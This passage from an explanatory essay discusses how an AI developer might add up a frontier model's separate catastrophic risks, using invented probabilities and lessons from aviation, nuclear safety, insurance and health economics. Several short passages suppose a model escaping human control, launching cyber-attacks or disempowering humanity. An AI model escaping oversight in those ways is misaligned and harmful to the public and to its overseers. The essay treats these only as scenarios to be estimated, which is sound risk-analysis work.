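| Overlapping as much as possible | 0.8 in 10,000 | 0.6 in 10,000 | 2.3 |

The expected number of catastrophes is the same in every row because overlap only moves catastrophes into the same years. Compared with independence, the greatest possible overlap cuts the chance of any catastrophe by about two thirds, but makes a year with several catastrophes about 3,000 times as likely.

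A developer might use the lower bound to argue that its overall risk is close to 0.8 in 10,000. But to get the chance of at least one catastrophe down to even 1 in 10,000, it would have to show that years with any catastrophe have 2.3 on average. Such clustering would be an odd defence, because governments and hospitals cope worst when disasters happen together.

Double counting is a better reason to lower the total. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was both a loss of control and a cyber-attack. If two of the invented developer's teams had each counted the same catastrophe of this kind, with a chance of 0.2 in 10,000, the sum would include it twice and the correct total would be 2.1 in 10,000. The developer can avoid this by assigning each scenario to only one risk before adding up the risks.

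### Dividing a total limit among the risks

The upper bound gives the developer a simple way to control the total risk without knowing how the individual risks are related. The developer can set a risk budget, in which the individual limits add up to no more than the overall limit. A model that stays within every individual limit must then also stay within the overall one.

The developer's limits already imply such a budget. Four limits of 1 in 10,000 allow a total of up to 4 in 10,000, so passing the individual tests does ensure something about the overall risk, as Measure 4.1 of the Code requires. But the developer must then defend 4 in 10,000 as an acceptable total. If it would accept only 1 in 10,000 for the whole model, an equal split would leave 0.25 in 10,000 for each risk, and all four would fail.

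A developer that never states a total can also raise it by accident. If it adds economic security to its list of risks, with a limit of 1 in 10,000, the implied total rises to 5 in 10,000. The same happens if it splits cyber offence into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks and gives each its own limit, even though the model has not changed.

#### Aviation's hundred failures

Aviation regulators avoided this by dividing their total limit of 1 in 10 million per flight hour among an assumed hundred failures. According to *AMJ 25.1309*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, nobody can tell whether an aircraft meets the total limit until engineers have analysed all its systems together. With a separate limit for each failure, the engineers working on the brakes can finish their analysis without waiting for those working on the flight controls.

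The guidance calls the figure of a hundred arbitrary. The history of the total is also less settled than its wide use suggests. The International Federation of Airworthiness puts the earlier rate of accidents related to aircraft systems at four per 10 million hours, so by its account meeting the target required a large improvement in safety, not just maintaining the existing level.

An aircraft with 300 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at its limit, would have three times the intended total risk. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the current American guidance, also lets a calculated probability of up to 3 in a billion count as "on the order of" the limit of 1 in a billion. Manufacturers must add up the probabilities of all the combinations of faults that could cause a particular catastrophic failure, but the guidance sets no numerical limit for the sum across different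 failures. The FAA states that its figures are not goals for the accident rate. It has kept them since the Concorde programme because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service.

An AI developer can divide the total into shares in the same way, but it has no such record. Until there is long experience with models of similar ability, it has to check the total as well as each share.

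#### Unequal shares

The shares don't have to be equal. With an invented total limit of 3 in 10,000, the developer could allow 0.9 in 10,000 for cyber offence, 0.7 for biological harm, 0.6 for loss of control and 0.5 for manipulation, and keep 0.3 in reserve for risks it hasn't identified. Unequal shares make sense if some risks are much harder to reduce than others.

The developer should fix each risk's share of the acceptable total before it sees the results, or it could set the shares to fit whatever its teams report. It should also be reluctant to change them later. If it could shift them freely, it could use better biological filters to justify weaker protection against cyber-attacks, although different people might suffer the consequences.

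### Adding estimates of unequal quality

Nuclear engineers calculate the total risk for a finished plant. They often count damage to the reactor's core, which can follow from a broken pipe, a fire, a flood or an earthquake, at full power or during a shutdown. *Risk Aggregation for Nuclear Installations* (2021), a technical report from the International Atomic Energy Agency, gives the total frequency of core damage as the sum of the frequencies of all the scenarios that lead to it. Analysts can extend the sum to the spent fuel pools and other reactors at the same site, as long as the quantities describe comparable outcomes.

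Average estimates can be added even when they depend on the same uncertain assumptions. If the invented developer's four figures are averages over everything it considers possible, the correct average for the total is 2.3 in 10,000, even if the same testers produced all four. The possibility of a shared mistake widens the range around that average. Independent errors partly cancel, but if the testers were too optimistic about attackers in general, all four true risks could be higher than estimated.

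Adding the 95% upper bounds for four risks usually gives a more cautious estimate than a 95% upper bound for their total, as also happens when combining upper bounds for the factors of a single risk.

The worst case is when some teams report upper bounds and others report averages. In an invented example, the biological team reports the cautious upper bound of 2 in 10,000 from the previous section, while the other teams report averages. The total is then 3.7 in 10,000, and biological harm appears to account for 54% of it. If the biological team also reported an average, its share would be 26%, and cyber offence would be the largest risk. The developer could therefore spend its safety budget on the wrong risk. The IAEA report describes the same problem in nuclear plants, where one overly cautious estimate can make more realistic ones look unimportant.

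The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warns in its guidance that models of fires, earthquakes and shutdown conditions can be much more uncertain than models of equipment failures at full power. When analysts compare the total risk with a safety criterion, the NRC wants them to also consider how much each hazard contributes and how uncertain that contribution is.

The differences between AI risks are probably greater. Analysts of ransomware can draw on thousands of past attacks, whereas an estimate for catastrophic loss of control depends almost entirely on judgement. A developer that publishes only the total, "2.3 in 10,000", would hide this difference, so it should also give each risk's contribution and the evidence behind it.

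Great uncertainty about a risk matters less when that risk contributes little to the total. The IAEA report gives the example of adding 1 in 10 million per year to 1 in 10,000 per year, which leaves the total practically unchanged. But none of the invented model's four risks is small enough to ignore.

Coarse estimates can also be added, but the total may be too imprecise to show whether a model meets a limit. Wisakanto and colleagues provide a tool that combines the estimates for all assessed AI risks into a report card. If an assessor placed each of the four invented risks in a band from 0.1 to 1 in 10,000, the sum would lie between 0.4 and 4 in 10,000, so the assessor couldn't tell whether the model would meet a total limit of 2 in 10,000.

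### Common causes

Theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, could raise all four risks at once, because a thief could run the model without filters, account checks or monitoring. To see the effect on the total, suppose theft has a 1% chance of happening each year and accounts for half of each invented risk.

| Systemic risk | Chance of catastrophe in a year with theft | Part of the yearly risk due to theft | Part due to everything else |
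|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 0.3% | 0.3 in 10,000 | 0.3 in 10,000 |
| Cyber offence | 0.4% | 0.4 in 10,000 | 0.4 in 10,000 |
| Loss of control | 0.25% | 0.25 in 10,000 | 0.25 in 10,000 |
| Harmful manipulation | 0.2% | 0.2 in 10,000 | 0.2 in 10,000 |
| Sum | 1.15% | 1.15 in 10,000 | 1.15 in 10,000 |

The biological figure of 0.3% matches the earlier estimate for the model without any safeguards. If the risks are otherwise independent, the chance of two or more catastrophes in the same year is about 0.005 in 10,000. That is 25 times as high as without the common cause. The chance of at least one catastrophe is still 2.295 in 10,000.

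The common cause thus barely reduces the chance of at least one catastrophe, because each remains unlikely even after a theft. To justify a much lower total, a developer would have to show not only that its risks share a cause, but also that this cause would make several catastrophes nearly certain if it occurred.

Knowing about the common cause still helps the developer choose safeguards. Preventing theft entirely would halve the total. Perfect biological filters on the developer's own servers would remove at most 0.3 in 10,000, since they wouldn't affect a stolen copy.

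A shared safeguard creates the same problem. One filter may screen biological, cyber and manipulation requests, and a single trick may get past it for all three. If each team writes its own risk model and assumes a 2% chance that the filter fails, the developer may treat the one filter as three separate filters. According to the NRC, nuclear analysts can combine all hazards in one integrated model, keep a separate model for each, or mix the two. In an integrated model, the shared filter appears only once, so its failure affects every risk that depends on it.

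Aircraft manufacturers have to look for such connections too. The FAA guidance describes three kinds of check on whether failures are really independent:

- *Location*: whether a failure that is harmless on its own could damage equipment installed nearby.
- *Outside events*: whether a fire, a burst tyre or a bird strike could disable several systems at once.
- *Shared errors*: whether the same mistake in design, manufacturing or maintenance could affect components that are supposed to back each other up.

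An AI developer could ask similar questions about its safeguards. Two filters on the same server may both fail if an attacker takes control of it. Two filters from different suppliers may have been trained on the same examples and fail on the same inputs. A tired reviewer may approve faulty settings for both.

### When one harm makes another likelier

A common cause can affect several risks directly, and one harm can also trigger another. In a study of accidents at nuclear sites with several reactors, Stutzke (2014) distinguishes events such as earthquakes, which can hit all the reactors, from accidents that begin at one reactor and spread to others through shared equipment, fire or operators' actions.

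Several such links are plausible for a frontier model. A cyber-attack could disable the systems a developer uses to monitor its models, making loss of control more likely. A model outside human control could launch cyber-attacks itself. Manipulation of officials could delay the decision to shut down a dangerous model.

Suppose a cyber catastrophe has a 10% chance of causing a loss-of-control catastrophe in the same year. This adds 0.08 in 10,000 to the annual chance of a loss-of-control catastrophe, so the expected number of catastrophes rises slightly. The chance of at least one catastrophe doesn't change, because the additional ones happen only in years that already had a cyber catastrophe. But the chance of both happening in the same year becomes about 2,000 times what it would be if they were independent.

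Smaller events can add more to the total because they are more common. In another invented example, there is a 1% chance per year that attackers cripple the developer's monitoring without directly causing a catastrophe. If they do, there is a 0.5% chance that catastrophic loss of control follows. Together, these add 0.5 in 10,000 to the yearly risk of loss of control. If the loss-of-control team had assumed that monitoring always works, its estimate would have left this out. The true loss-of-control risk would be 1 in 10,000, exactly at the limit, and the total would be 2.8 in 10,000.

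Adding up the individual risk estimates gives an upper bound on the total risk only if each estimate covers every route to its catastrophe, including routes that begin with another risk. Developers that divide the work among separate teams are likely to miss some of these routes. The teams could find more of them by meeting to discuss how a failure in one team's area would change the others' estimates than by each running another round of tests.

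#### Bayesian networks

Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. One tool they suggest is the Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it directly influences. Each event has a table of its probabilities for every combination of outcomes of the events that point to it.

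In the theft example, the developer draws an arrow from theft to each of the four catastrophes. It then needs nine numbers: the probability of theft and two probabilities for each catastrophe, one with theft and one without. Specifying every combination of the five events separately would take 31 numbers. The network needs fewer because it assumes that theft explains all the dependence between the catastrophes.

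The developer can then update every estimate when it learns something new. If it discovers a theft, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that year rises from 2.3 in 10,000 to about 115 in 10,000, and its justification for the model no longer holds. If a biological catastrophe happens, the probability that somebody has stolen the model rises from 1% to 50%, and the chance of a cyber catastrophe in the same year rises from 0.8 to about 20 in 10,000.

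A Bayesian network can't contain a loop, so the developer can't draw arrows in both directions between loss of control and cyber-attacks. Instead, the developer has to divide time into stages, so that each event can influence the other in the next stage, and supply the conditional probabilities, most of which are guesses. Even so, a critic who doubts the 1% chance of theft can change that number and see the effect on all four risks.

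### The insurance formula

Insurers combine unlike risks every year, and their method looks like a convenient shortcut. Under Solvency II, the EU's rules for insurance companies, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 1 in 200 years. The standard formula first calculates the capital for each type of risk and then combines the results using a correlation matrix, a table of assumed correlations between every pair of risks. For two risks with capital requirements A and B and a correlation of r, the combined requirement is:

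√(A² + B² + 2 × r × A × B)

If each of the two risks requires €100 million and their correlation is 0.25, the insurer needs √(10,000 + 10,000 + 5,000), or about €158 million. This is less than €200 million because the two risks are unlikely to have their worst years together. With a correlation of 0 the insurer would need about €141 million, and with a correlation of 1 it would need all €200 million.

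Putting the four invented probabilities into this formula would be a mistake. With correlations of zero, it would give a total of 1.19 in 10,000, about half the true chance of at least one catastrophe. The formula gives insurers a discount because a good year for storm damage can help pay for a bad year for car accidents, but a year without a biological catastrophe does not offset a cyber catastrophe.

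Using losses instead of probabilities doesn't solve the problem. The invented model causes no catastrophe in more than 99.9% of years, so its loss from catastrophes in a 1-in-200 year is zero. The formula would then combine four zeros and give a capital requirement of zero.

The developer could look at much rarer years, but it would need to know how the risks behave together in those years, and a single correlation is a poor guide to that. Two types of loss may be almost unrelated in ordinary years but strongly related in a crisis. In the theft example, biological and cyber catastrophes are 25 times as likely to coincide as if they were independent, yet their correlation is only about 0.002, and rounding it to zero would leave out the common cause.

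The developer could not correct that error from any record, because the two invented catastrophes would coincide only about once in eight million years. Touzet and colleagues also mention copulas, mathematical functions that join separate probability distributions into one and can describe stronger dependence in extreme cases. A developer who believes that disasters cluster can use a copula to express that belief, but without data on disasters, the developer still has to choose how strongly they cluster. Reasoning about causes such as theft is more useful here, since experts can at least argue about how a thief might get in.

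### Risks that are not on the list

The sum of the four risks' probabilities is an upper bound for those four, but it doesn't cover a fifth risk that nobody has examined. IAEA safety guidance, which the report on aggregation quotes, addresses a similar gap in nuclear assessments. An operator showing that a plant meets a safety goal should include every hazard and every operating state, unless the goal is narrower or the operator can show in another way that the omissions don't threaten compliance.

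Small omissions can matter when there are many of them. Suppose the invented developer drops 20 minor risks from its analysis because each has a chance of only 0.05 in 10,000. Together they add 1 in 10,000, more than any one of the four risks it kept. A developer that screens out small risks therefore needs a limit on their combined chance.

The total omits risks that nobody has thought of. Comparing the developer's scenarios with recent incidents gives a crude estimate of how much is missing. In a hypothetical review, 4 of 20 serious AI incidents match none of the scenarios. If the same proportion held for catastrophes, the list would cover only 80% of the risk, and the total would be about 2.9 in 10,000 instead of 2.3. Ordinary incidents may be a poor guide to catastrophes, but a reserve of zero for unlisted risks would imply that the list is complete, which is harder to defend.

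The NRC calls this problem completeness uncertainty. It advises against trusting precise risk figures alone and relies on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that don't depend on predicting the exact accident. An AI developer has some similar protections, such as releasing a model to a small group first, watching for unusual activity and keeping the ability to switch the model off. These may limit a harm that none of its scenarios included, but a developer that lets anyone download the model loses most of them.

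### Ten models over five years

A yearly figure for one model also leaves out the other models and the following years. If ten models each have the invented total of 2.3 in 10,000 and all remain in use for five years, there are 50 model-years of risk. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is:

1 − (1 − 0.00023)^50 ≈ 0.0114, or about 1.1%

With a hundred such models over the same period, it would be about 11%. No single model would be more dangerous, and each could have passed all its developer's tests. Comparing each model only with its predecessor would make the accumulated risk even harder to notice.

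The calculation may overstate the risk from misuse because it can count the same attackers once for each model. The biological estimate, for example, assumes three serious attempts per year and a 2% chance that the safeguards fail. If three groups made those attempts and each used only one of the ten models, the biological risk from all ten would still be 0.6 in 10,000. The estimate for each model would be too high, because it assumes that all three groups use that model.

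But if every group tried all ten models, the chance of getting past at least one set of safeguards would be 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, assuming the safeguards fail independently. The biological risk would be about 5.5 in 10,000, close to the simple sum of 6 in 10,000. If one model's safeguards failed half the time, attackers who chose that model would raise the risk to 15 in 10,000, however careful the other nine developers were.

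Loss of control risk adds up more directly, because one model can escape without another failing. Several models might also share a flaw if their developers used similar training methods, so a catastrophe with one would be a reason to raise the risk estimates for the others immediately.

### Who can answer for the sum?

Measure 4.1 concerns the overall systemic risk from one model, so a developer can satisfy it without adding up the risks from all its own models or from its competitors' models. This is a weak excuse for ignoring the combined risk from its own models, because the developer decides how many to offer and when to withdraw old ones. If it kept three models like the invented one on the market, their combined risk would be about 6.9 in 10,000 per year, and nobody else would be in a better position to calculate or reduce it.

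A company can't answer for the whole industry in the same way, because it doesn't know its competitors' estimates and can't make them withdraw a model. Holding each company responsible for the total would also mean that a careful developer could fail because of a rival's decisions. But a company that sets its limit as if it were alone in the market wrongly assumes that other companies add no risk.

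A developer could at least make that assumption explicit. Suppose it believes that society should accept a total risk of no more than 10 in 10,000 per year from all frontier models, and that ten comparable models are in use. An equal share would be 1 in 10,000 per model, and the invented model, with an overall risk of 2.3 in 10,000, would fail. If there were only four comparable models, the share would be 2.5 in 10,000 and it would pass. The result therefore depends on how many other models are in use as well as on the developer's measurements of its own model.

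The AI Office is better placed to add up the risks, since it receives Model Reports from every company that follows the Code. At present it would struggle, because one developer may report a percentage and another the word "moderate". It would also have to choose how to divide an acceptable total. Equal shares per model would favour companies that put everything into one very capable system, while equal shares per company would treat a start-up with a thousand users like a firm with a billion. Every new company at the frontier would also reduce the others' shares, so a model that was acceptable at release could exceed its share a year later without having changed.

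## Can deaths, money, rights and loss of control be measured on one scale?

The totals so far, such as the 2.3 in 10,000 from adding the four invented probabilities, count every catastrophe as equally bad. But a biological attack mainly kills people, a cyber-attack mainly costs money, and large-scale manipulation might corrupt an election without doing either. Ziosi and colleagues write that such harms "may seem incommensurable", meaning that they appear to have no common scale. They also find that developers' safety frameworks often include nothing about how to combine them.

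### What a sum requires

Deaths can be added to other deaths, but they can't be added to euros until somebody sets an exchange rate. The numbers must also measure amounts rather than ranks. Finishing positions in a race can't be added up to get a time, because the runner in second place may be a second or an hour behind the winner.

Measure 3.4 of *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lets a developer express a risk estimate as a label such as "moderate" or "critical". "Critical" is worse than "moderate", but the labels don't show how much worse. To compare two versions of a model by adding up their labels, the developer has to turn the labels into numbers, and the result depends on which numbers it picks.

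| Numbers for low, moderate, high, critical | Version with one critical and three moderate risks | Version with four high risks | Version that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 10 | 12 | The one with a critical risk |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 1,030 | 400 | The one with four high risks |

Both sets of numbers keep the labels in the right order, so the labels give no reason to prefer either set. To get a total, a developer has to define each label as a range of probability and harm, then add the ranges.

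### Errors in risk matrices

The Code also accepts a risk matrix, a grid with probability on one axis, severity on the other and a rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare the expected harm of only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. Most other pairs land in cells with the same rating, or in cells whose ranges of expected harm overlap.

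A matrix can also put hazards in the wrong order. In one of Cox's examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, and the grid divides each at 0.5. A hazard is "low" if both values are below 0.5, "high" if both are above, and "medium" otherwise. Suppose that more severe hazards are less probable, with probability always equal to 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with a probability of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is then medium, with an expected harm of 0.065. One with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 is low, but its expected harm is 0.14, more than twice as much. Every medium hazard in this example has a lower expected harm than every low one, so using the matrix to decide which hazard to reduce first would be worse than choosing at random.

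Small harms are usually more common than catastrophes, so a developer's risk matrix might rate biological risk as "unlikely" and "very high impact", and manipulation as "likely" and "moderate impact". The developer can't tell from these ratings alone which risk is larger.

### Money

Governments already use money to compare safety with other goods, usually through the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay €50 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay €5 million for a measure that prevents one death on average, so the value of a statistical life would be €5 million. Economists estimate real values from surveys and from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million for 2024, while British transport planners use a little over £2 million.

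With a monetary value per death, the invented developer can compare its biological and cyber risks. Its cyber catastrophe would cause €1 trillion in damage. The developer defines a biological catastrophe only as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people, so the comparison depends on how many people such an attack would kill on average. The next table uses an invented value of €10 million per death.

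| Average deaths in a biological catastrophe | Cost | Compared with the cyber catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | €20 billion | One fiftieth as bad |
| 100,000 | €1 trillion | Equally bad |
| 5 million | €50 trillion | Fifty times as bad |

The earlier sum of probabilities counted both catastrophes equally, so it implicitly put a price on each death. If a biological catastrophe killed 2,000 people on average, treating it as equal to €1 trillion in damage would value each death at €500 million. If it killed 100,000, the expected losses would be €60 million per year for biological harm and €80 million for cyber offence, which the developer could add to get €140 million.

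Putting a dollar value on deaths is least reliable for the largest disasters. What people will pay for slightly safer roads is weak evidence of how they would value the survival of a country. At $10 million per death, a catastrophe that killed 500 million people would count as a loss of $5,000 trillion, about 45 times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay that much, so the figure isn't an ordinary price.

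People's willingness to pay for safety also rises with income. A developer that used each country's own monetary value for a death would give a death in a poor country less weight than one in a rich country, which is hard to defend when its model endangers people in both. It can use one value for everyone, but that is a moral decision rather than a measurement.

When a harm has no market price, economists have to ask people what they would pay to prevent it, and the answers can bear little relation to the size of the harm. In an American survey from the early 1990s, people said on average that they would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. A developer that asked people what they would pay to prevent the manipulation of one election or of ten might also get similar amounts for both. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis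 poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under great uncertainty, partly because harms like these are difficult to quantify.

### Years of healthy life

Health economists often count lost years of healthy life instead of putting a price on lives. They multiply the years people live with an illness or injury by a weight between 0 and 1 for its severity, then add the years people lose by dying early. For example, suppose an attack kills 1,000 people who would each have lived 40 more years, and leaves 10,000 others with an injury of weight 0.2 for 30 years. The deaths account for 40,000 lost years and the injuries for 60,000, so a developer that counted only deaths would miss more than half of the harm.

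Researchers for the Global Burden of Disease study based the weights on people's judgements. They described pairs of people with different conditions to about 30,000 respondents, asked which person was healthier, and calculated the weights from how often respondents agreed. This works because most people understand the question and give broadly similar answers, even in different countries. Nobody has comparable results on whether losing one's privacy is worse than living under a government that owes its power to manipulation.

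A health scale can include part of the harm from a cyber-attack, such as the deaths of patients because a hospital's computers are down. Including the financial loss as well requires a price for a year of healthy life, and official prices differ. England's health service has long paid for treatments that cost up to about £20,000 to £30,000 per year of healthy life gained, while the British Treasury's guidance on public spending uses £70,000. The health service's figure reflects what else its budget could buy, and the Treasury's reflects what people would pay. For the 100,000 lost years in the example, using £70,000 instead of £25,000 raises the total from £2.5 billion to £7 billion.

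### Severity classes

A developer can also sort different kinds of harm into classes and treat all harms in a class as equally severe. The risk assessment tool from Wisakanto and colleagues has six classes, from "marginal but non-trivial" to "globally catastrophic". They set the boundaries in deaths first, then looked for equivalent amounts of other harms. The second class starts at about 20 deaths, and the next four boundaries are 34, 55, 89 and 144 times the one before, because they expect harm from AI to spread through society in increasingly large jumps. The next table shows where each class starts and how many dollars they equate with one death.

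| Class | Deaths | Damage | Implied dollars per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2 | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 3 | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4 | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5 | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6 | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The figure of $40 billion looks like a misprint for $400 billion, which would restore the usual rate. The rate may be lower in the top class because the world doesn't own enough to lose $5,000 trillion. The tool also equates one death with about 300 people being unemployed for a year or more, which implies about $33,000 per unemployed person. These rates are disputable, but anyone can find them and propose others, which is harder when a team has agreed in a meeting to call a harm "severe".

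Other equivalences in the tool rest on judgement alone. For example, its fourth class includes both the Iraq War and Brexit. People who voted for Brexit would not call it a harm, and many who opposed it might not compare it to a war. The definitions have no separate line for rights, although "social disruption" includes martial law.

Loss of control is especially hard to place on a common scale because the term describes an event rather than the amount of harm. A model that escapes might cause a small theft or kill millions, and the developer can rate those consequences like any others. But people may also object to losing control over their future even if nobody dies and everybody is well fed. Wisakanto and colleagues put an AI system that robustly disempowers humanity in the top severity class, alongside one that creates new weapons of mass destruction. This implies that permanent disempowerment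 is at least about as bad as 500 million deaths. No survey or market supports this or any other exchange rate between disempowerment and deaths.

The tool's matrix then turns each combination of severity and probability into a risk level from 0 to 9, and Cox's criticism applies to it too. A 1 in 2,000 chance of 2 million deaths gets level 5, while a 1 in 60 million chance of 600 million deaths gets level 6. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 in the first case and 10 in the second. The higher level would make sense only to someone who considers the collapse of civilisation more than 100 times worse than the number of deaths suggests.

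Wisakanto and colleagues report the highest risk level instead of adding the levels up, and give separate results for six kinds of damage to society, because they think a single figure for the whole system loses critical information.

### Asking experts to rate everything

Experts may be able to compare these harms even if no formula can. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, from discrimination to weapons. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk, they estimated the probability of five levels of severity, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", by 2030. They considered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, financial loss, privacy, democratic norms, and human and civil rights.

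The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes if organisations and governments carried on as before. The five risks with the most severe expected harm were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyber-attacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the experts' estimates of the chance of catastrophe were lower, but still above 5% for all 24 risks.

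The survey shows that experts are willing to put unlike harms on one scale. The meaning of the results depends on the definition of "catastrophic", which covers more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of privacy or democratic norms. The first two thresholds equate one death with $100,000, whereas Wisakanto and colleagues' tool usually uses $10 million. At that rate, the financial threshold matching 1 million deaths would be $10 trillion. Financial damage can therefore make a risk count as catastrophic at a much lower level of harm than deaths can, which favours high estimates for economic risks.

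A developer can't add these percentages either. The same catastrophe could appear under several headings, because competitive dynamics between companies are largely a cause of other risks, and dangerous capabilities make many weapons and cyber-attacks possible. If 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 85%, but nothing in the survey supports treating them as independent. The estimates also cover AI worldwide, so they can't show how severe the risks from a developer's own model are, though they may help it decide which risks to examine.

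### Weighted scores

Many organisations score each kind of risk, give each score a weight for its importance, and add the results. Suppose the invented developer is choosing between two versions of its model. Version A has strict filters against biological misuse, which work by scanning users' private conversations. Version B scans much less. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is worse, version A scores 2 for biological risk and 8 for risk to rights, while version B scores 5 and 4. If w is the weight of biological risk and the two weights add up to 1, the totals are:

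A: 2w + 8(1 − w)  B: 5w + 4(1 − w)

| Weight of biological risk | Weight of rights | Version A | Version B | Version that looks safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.5 | B |
| 4/7, or about 0.57 | 3/7, or about 0.43 | 4.57 | 4.57 | Neither |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 4.7 | A |

Moving from B to A improves the biological score by 3 points and worsens the rights score by 4. These changes cancel out when a biological point counts for four thirds of a rights point, which means weights of 4/7 for the biological score and 3/7 for the rights score. The order of the two models changes at that point, although the models themselves stay the same.

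The result of equal weighting depends on how each team built its scale, so equal weights are not neutral. If the biological team had scored out of 100, its scores would be 20 and 50. Version A would then get 14 and version B would get 27, so A would look safer.

Some teams try to put different risks on one scale by dividing each score by the worst score for that risk among the versions they are considering, then adding the results. For example, version A scores 2 for biological risk and 8 for rights, while version B scores 5 and 4. A's total is 2/5 + 8/8 = 1.4 and B's is 5/5 + 4/8 = 1.5, so A looks slightly safer. Then someone proposes version C, which scores 10 for biological risk and 8 for rights. Nobody would choose C, because it is worse than A on biological risk and no better on rights. But with C in the comparison, the biological scores are divided by 10 instead of 5, so A's total becomes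 1.2 and B's becomes 1.0, and B looks safer.

Piorkowski, Hind and Richards argue in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessments* (2022) that a summary score should be understandable to its users, show how each part contributed, and take context into account. They also say that a difference between two scores should reflect a meaningful difference in risk, a requirement they set for individual measures and extend to summaries. The gap between 5.0 and 4.5 in the example fails this test because a small change in the weights closes it.

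The developer can set the weights better by asking about actual changes, such as "Would you accept this much more scanning of private conversations to get this much less biological risk?" People can discuss that question, but hardly anyone knows whether biology in general deserves a weight of 0.5 or 0.7. The developer should then publish the weight at which its decision would change, so that readers can judge whether their own weights would lead to a different decision.

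#### What existing frameworks offer

Official frameworks give developers little help with choosing weights. Researchers compared twelve frameworks for assessing AI systems that included some guidance on combining risks. The frameworks came from governments, standards bodies, industry associations and AI institutes. To find them, the researchers searched an OECD database for countries with at least five AI laws or policies, looked through the websites of EU institutions, and checked earlier reviews.

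For each framework, they recorded how it defined risk, how much risk it treated as tolerable, whether the way it combined risks depended on how the AI system was used, whether it quantified risks, and how detailed its rules for combining them were.

Half of the frameworks had guidance for putting numbers on at least some risks, and four used only qualitative scales. Most of the numbers came from labels. One framework, for instance, gave 1 point for "little to no impact" on people's rights and 2 points for "moderate". Adding such points raises the same problem as adding up finishing positions. The researchers found three types of numerical rule for combining risks: taking the highest score, averaging the scores, and adding some scores while subtracting others. None of these rules had weights that varied with how the system was used, and the frameworks that did consider use gave only general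 advice.

The researchers recommended that specialists in each field agree on weights with experts in ethics and law. In medical imaging, for example, reliability might count for more than in other fields. This is sensible for a system with one purpose, but a general-purpose model may both read scans and write advertisements, so its developer would need either many sets of weights or one set that doesn't account for the differences between uses. The researchers acknowledged that it remains unclear how to combine the abilities of such models into an overall assessment.

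### Can a violation of rights be offset?

Some critics reject a common scale even if someone could find the right weights. The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski doubts that anyone can quantify violations of fundamental rights. She also warns that adding up risks encourages trade-offs in which society may overlook harm to individuals and their claim to compensation. Karen Yeung, a legal scholar in Britain, argues that harms to rights are difficult to express in terms of risk management, both conceptually and practically.

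The objection is clearest in the choice between versions A and B. Under a weighted score, enough biological safety can outweigh a loss of privacy. But a right is supposed to protect a person from being sacrificed whenever others would gain more. Someone wrongly denied asylum by a model has just as much reason to complain even if the same model has made thousands of strangers slightly safer. Such exchanges are normal in safety engineering, however. Ziosi and colleagues cite the principle of "globally at least equivalent", under which an organisation may accept a risk if it has achieved an equal or greater risk reduction elsewhere.

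The usual reply is that the developer has to trade one harm for another anyway. If it releases version B, it accepts 3 more points of biological risk for 4 fewer points of risk to rights. Someone who agreed with the scores could work out that the developer gave biological risk a weight of at most 4/7. A developer that doesn't write down its weights still makes the trade-off, but in a way that is harder for others to criticise.

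This reply is correct about the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that every trade-off is legitimate. A developer may choose B because it believes it must not scan private conversations en masse, whatever the benefit. An observer can calculate a weight from this choice, but the developer didn't use one, and it would make the same choice even if the biological benefit doubled.

An absolute prohibition on violating rights is hard to apply when harm is uncertain, because almost any widely used product has some chance of contributing to a violation. A developer that refused every such chance could release nothing, so it would have to decide what probability is too high. This would set a risk tolerance for rights, without necessarily trading them against money or lives.

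European law falls between these two positions. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit a right if this is necessary and proportionate to an objective of general interest, but it must respect the essence of the right. Some rights, such as the right not to be tortured, allow no exceptions. The Charter is addressed to public authorities rather than companies, but a developer could reason the same way. It could weigh modest, targeted scanning against biological safety, and rule out permanent surveillance of everyone without weighing it.

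### Ranking without a common scale

A developer might hope to avoid assigning weights to harms by only ranking its options on each one. Social choice theory studies how to combine rankings, usually those of voters, and here each kind of harm takes the place of a voter. In another invented example, three versions of a model rank as follows.

| Harm | Safest version | Second | Most dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
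| Deaths | A | B | C |
| Financial loss | B | C | A |
| Violations of rights | C | A | B |

Version A is safer than B on two of the three harms, B is safer than C on two, and C is safer than A on two. Majority voting across the harms therefore produces no winner, because whichever version the developer chooses, another is safer on two of the three.

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no cleverer rule can fully solve this problem. With at least three options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

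- It produces a consistent overall ranking, whatever the individual rankings are.
- If one option is better on every harm, it ranks higher overall.
- The order of two options doesn't depend on how a third one ranks.
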